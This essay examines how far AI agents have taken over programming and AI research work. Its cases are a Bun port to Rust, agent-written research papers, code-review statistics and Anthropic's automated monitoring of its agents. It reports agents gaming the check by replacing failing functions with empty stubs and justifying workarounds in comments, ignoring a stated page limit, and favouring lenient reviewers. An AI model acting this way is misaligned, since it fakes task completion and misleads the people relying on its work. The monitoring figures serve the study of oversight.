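Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a much longer job. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of those mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to translate them, with no time to fix or add anything else.

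In May 2026 he had a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 do it in 11 days. About 50 automated workflows ran one after another or side by side, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. At their fastest they produced about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. Compiling the new code produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through file by file. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Every test passed on Linux a day and a half later.

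Sumner's part was small but continued throughout the job. He chose Rust and decided to translate everything at once, copying the old program's structure as closely as possible. He spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then read the guide it wrote from that discussion. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, and when something went wrong he had the model change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand.

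If the small team had been three engineers, the port would have taken about 660 person-days. Sumner spent 11 days, plus his preparation. This case is strong evidence against the view that people will keep doing a large share of the execution.

The job was, however, unusually well specified. The old program already defined what the new one had to do, and Bun's tests are in a third language, so the same tests could be used on the Rust version unchanged. They make about a million checks. The agents went wrong where an instruction left room for interpretation. When they were told to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. They also began to write long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner was still writing the specification after the work had started. He added a rule that the agents reviewing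 the code should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem was gone.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was describing his employer's product. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) did a small check by searching his computer's copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He found the names of 563 Rust source files and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. As of 19 July, that version of Bun had not yet had a regular release of its own. His check shows that the port works well enough to ship inside a popular product, but not whether it has fewer memory faults than the original, which was the reason for making it.

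### Research without a specification

AI research often has no old program to copy and no test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The answers were not online, so the agents could not look them up. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and rented graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

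The agents did the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing folder and repaired it. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

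The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from ideas similar to the authors' own but gave them up after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with over half of their credit unspent, and both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit even though they had been told about it. When agents abandon a promising idea too early, more computing time doesn't help them, because they have misjudged what would count as an answer, and that judgment is part of specifying the task.

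Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. However, AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same objections, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways in a repeat of one experiment. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open questions like these and how much consists of improving a known score, which agents do well.

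OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff were using agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task that researchers had given to agents, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks.

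The figure supports the critics less firmly than it seems to. It also means that some of these tasks, possibly close to half, ran from start to finish without anyone intervening. An intervention also doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake, since a researcher who looks at the first graph and realises that she wants a different experiment has intervened too. The count therefore mixes repairs to the execution, which a better agent would make unnecessary, with changes to the goal, which would still be needed. It leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain, and the task lengths are estimates, whereas METR times people for its horizons.

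According to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. It also says that very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. That is poor evidence that people make these decisions, because an agent could make one in a few words, such as "Drop the second experiment."

Anthropic has measured the same change with an index, published on 17 September 2026, that rates the company's AI research and development on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 the AI system does large chunks of work under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4,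 up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* would mean that the system finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

This scale has the weakness that critics of automation levels describe. One engineer may read every line an agent writes while another only glances at its summary, and both tasks can count as AL4. "Nothing at AL5" is also true whether people have kept four stages of the work or one. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's admission that there is no standard method and that AI systems are helping to judge work done by AI. If Anthropic rated February and August in the same way, the rise is more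 trustworthy than the 26%, because a jump of 25 points in six months is hard to explain by leniency that was the same in both months.

### Who checks the work

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the program. Every approval leaves a record, so this checking is easy to study. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company, who wrote 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told the staff to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The company supplied data but took no part in the analysis.

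Output did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month for each active developer to 44.3. AI's own contribution is harder to isolate. By comparing each developer before and after adopting the tools, and allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues arrive at a more cautious gain of 46%. Either way, somebody had to deal with more code:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
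| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI program reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2 |

Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 went through without human review. There are now 310, and about 99 of them go through without human review, nine times as many. People are reviewing more code than before, but a smaller share of the total.

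Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but a reviewer who has twice the load and never comments starts to resemble the inattentive contract checker, who costs the firm money and catches little.

Surprisingly, quality did not fall by the measures He and colleagues used. Developers had to reverse no larger a share of changes than before, and an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. Someone who doubts the value of human checking could cite these results as good evidence, but He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop. Counting reversals doesn't detect slow damage, such as code that works today but that nobody can maintain next year, and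 the company may have let AI write the safer changes.

People have given up less oversight in the open-source projects of AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations and found traces of AI authorship in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it studied. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, the same rate as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already low, at about 50%, before agents existed. The method detects only AI use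 that leaves a trace, so the other 83% of pull requests must include some AI-written code.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that people reviewing an agent's work often steer the agent rather than judge the code independently.

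According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, writing it ten times faster cuts the total from ten hours to 2.8, and no further increase in writing speed can bring it below two.

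There is therefore strong pressure to remove people from checking, and Anthropic's supervision of its own agents shows how far this can go. In August, about 30,000 of these agents were working at any one time, and an automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system, which reads the records afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week for another automatic check, and about 50 of these reached a person. Business Today reports that one or two records per thousand were flagged, so people at Anthropic looked at about one record in every one or two million through this channel.

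A person can reasonably read fifty cases a week, and by the checking rule this may be the best use of scarce attention. It works only if the automatic filters select the right fifty. A person who sees one record in a million cannot independently check whether they do unless she also reads some of the records the filters did not flag.

### Agents getting in one another's way

Sumner's port, in which one person was in charge of up to 64 agents, is also a good record of how machines coordinate with one another, because he wrote down the failures.

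About two minutes after the agents began translating all 1,448 files, one of them ran a command that set aside everyone's unfinished changes. Another ran the command that restores such changes, and a third command discarded unfinished work. Each command makes sense for a programmer with her own copy of the code, but these agents shared one copy, and their instructions didn't mention the other agents.

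Sumner divided the agents among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each, because giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk. He let them use version control only to save one named file, and he barred slow commands of any kind. No agent had to know what another was doing, so in Thompson's terms this was pooled interdependence, which common rules can handle. The rules also meant that agents could no longer compile the program to test their own changes, so a workflow compiled each part once at the start and handed out the list of errors.

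Written rules were sometimes too weak. Some of Bun's tests open as many network connections as the machine allows or start 10,000 processes, so an agent running one of them could stop all the other agents. In Sumner's words, this needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap the memory and processing power each test could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Klein, Woods and colleagues had recommended outside limits of this kind in 2004. Such limits matter more for agents that can write their own commands, and the failings that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra show why an agent may not follow a polite instruction.

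The agents spent most of their effort checking and correcting one another's work. In the stage that dealt with the 16,000 errors, they ran in groups of four. One agent wrote a fix, two looked for faults in it and one applied the corrections, so of 64 agents, 16 wrote fixes and 48 checked or corrected them. This ratio would be too expensive for a company using human engineers, but an extra agent costs little by comparison. Sumner did not try the job with fewer reviewers or with one agent working alone, so we can't tell from his account how much the other 48 contributed.

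The reviewing agents caught serious mistakes. One fix compiled cleanly but freed memory that another part of the program was still using, the kind of bug Bun was moving to Rust to avoid. The reviewer saw only the changed lines, not the reasoning behind them, and was instructed to assume the code was wrong. Sumner set it up this way because he thought an agent would be inclined to accept code it had written.

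This result is awkward for the theory of joint activity, in which common ground makes coordination easier. It does when partners are trying to build something together. But when one has to find the other's errors, they can share the error too, as the doctor and the program did when they misread the same scan. A designer of a group of agents (or of a hospital) might want those who do the work to have plenty of common ground with each other but little with those who check it.

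The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also had reviewers, but gained much less from them. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but kept the approach that the reviews had criticised. They also gave the most weight to the most lenient of the outside review programs. On Klein's ladder, which runs from noticing a signal to acting on it, the agents missed the step of understanding how bad the news was. The most damaging objections were in the same list as trivial ones, and the agents treated them alike.

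In the port, tests could often show whether a reviewer was right that a line would crash the program, but no test could show whether a paper's central idea was worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't judge how good the AI reviews of the papers were, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right about both.

### Which stages people have left

| Stage | Bun port | Two research papers | OpenAI's researchers |
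|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Sumner | The papers' authors | People |
| Specifying | The old code, its tests and Sumner | Agents, poorly | Mostly people |
| Executing | Agents | Agents | Agents, often with a person stepping in |
| Checking | Tests and agents, while Sumner read the output | AI reviewers, then the authors | People judge which results to pursue |
| Fitting the result in | Sumner decided to merge it | Not reached | People decide what to scale up or release |

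People no longer do most of the execution in software, at least on well-specified tasks, so arguments that machines are too clumsy for this stage are out of date. The interventions at OpenAI are the main evidence that people are still needed in execution, but some of them probably belong to a different stage.

People still check much of the work that AI agents do, but they now check each change less, and the company that He and colleagues studied has so far found no obvious harm in that. When tests can show whether the work is right, as they did for most of the Bun port, human review adds little. It mattered more for the two rejected papers, where AI reviewers found the faults but a human expert was still needed to judge that they were fatal.

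Researchers have given too little attention to fitting a result into existing work. A study by He and colleagues suggests that this may be hard for agents. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in parts of the company's code that dated from 2022 or later, and by 12% in older parts, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Old code has more that depends on it and more reasons that nobody wrote down. The older parts were also in older programming languages, so He and colleagues can't tell which of these held the agents back. Bun's age was no obstacle, but there the whole program moved at once, so the agents did not have to fit new work around somebody else's.

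The table's top row has the least evidence, although it seems to be where the critics' case is strongest. People set the goal in all three cases, but the research experiment was designed that way, and Sumner never asked the model what Bun needed. No study here let agents choose what was worth doing and then compared their choices with people's. The closest evidence is the research agents' choice of what to try, which went badly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions and run the experiments with less human supervision.
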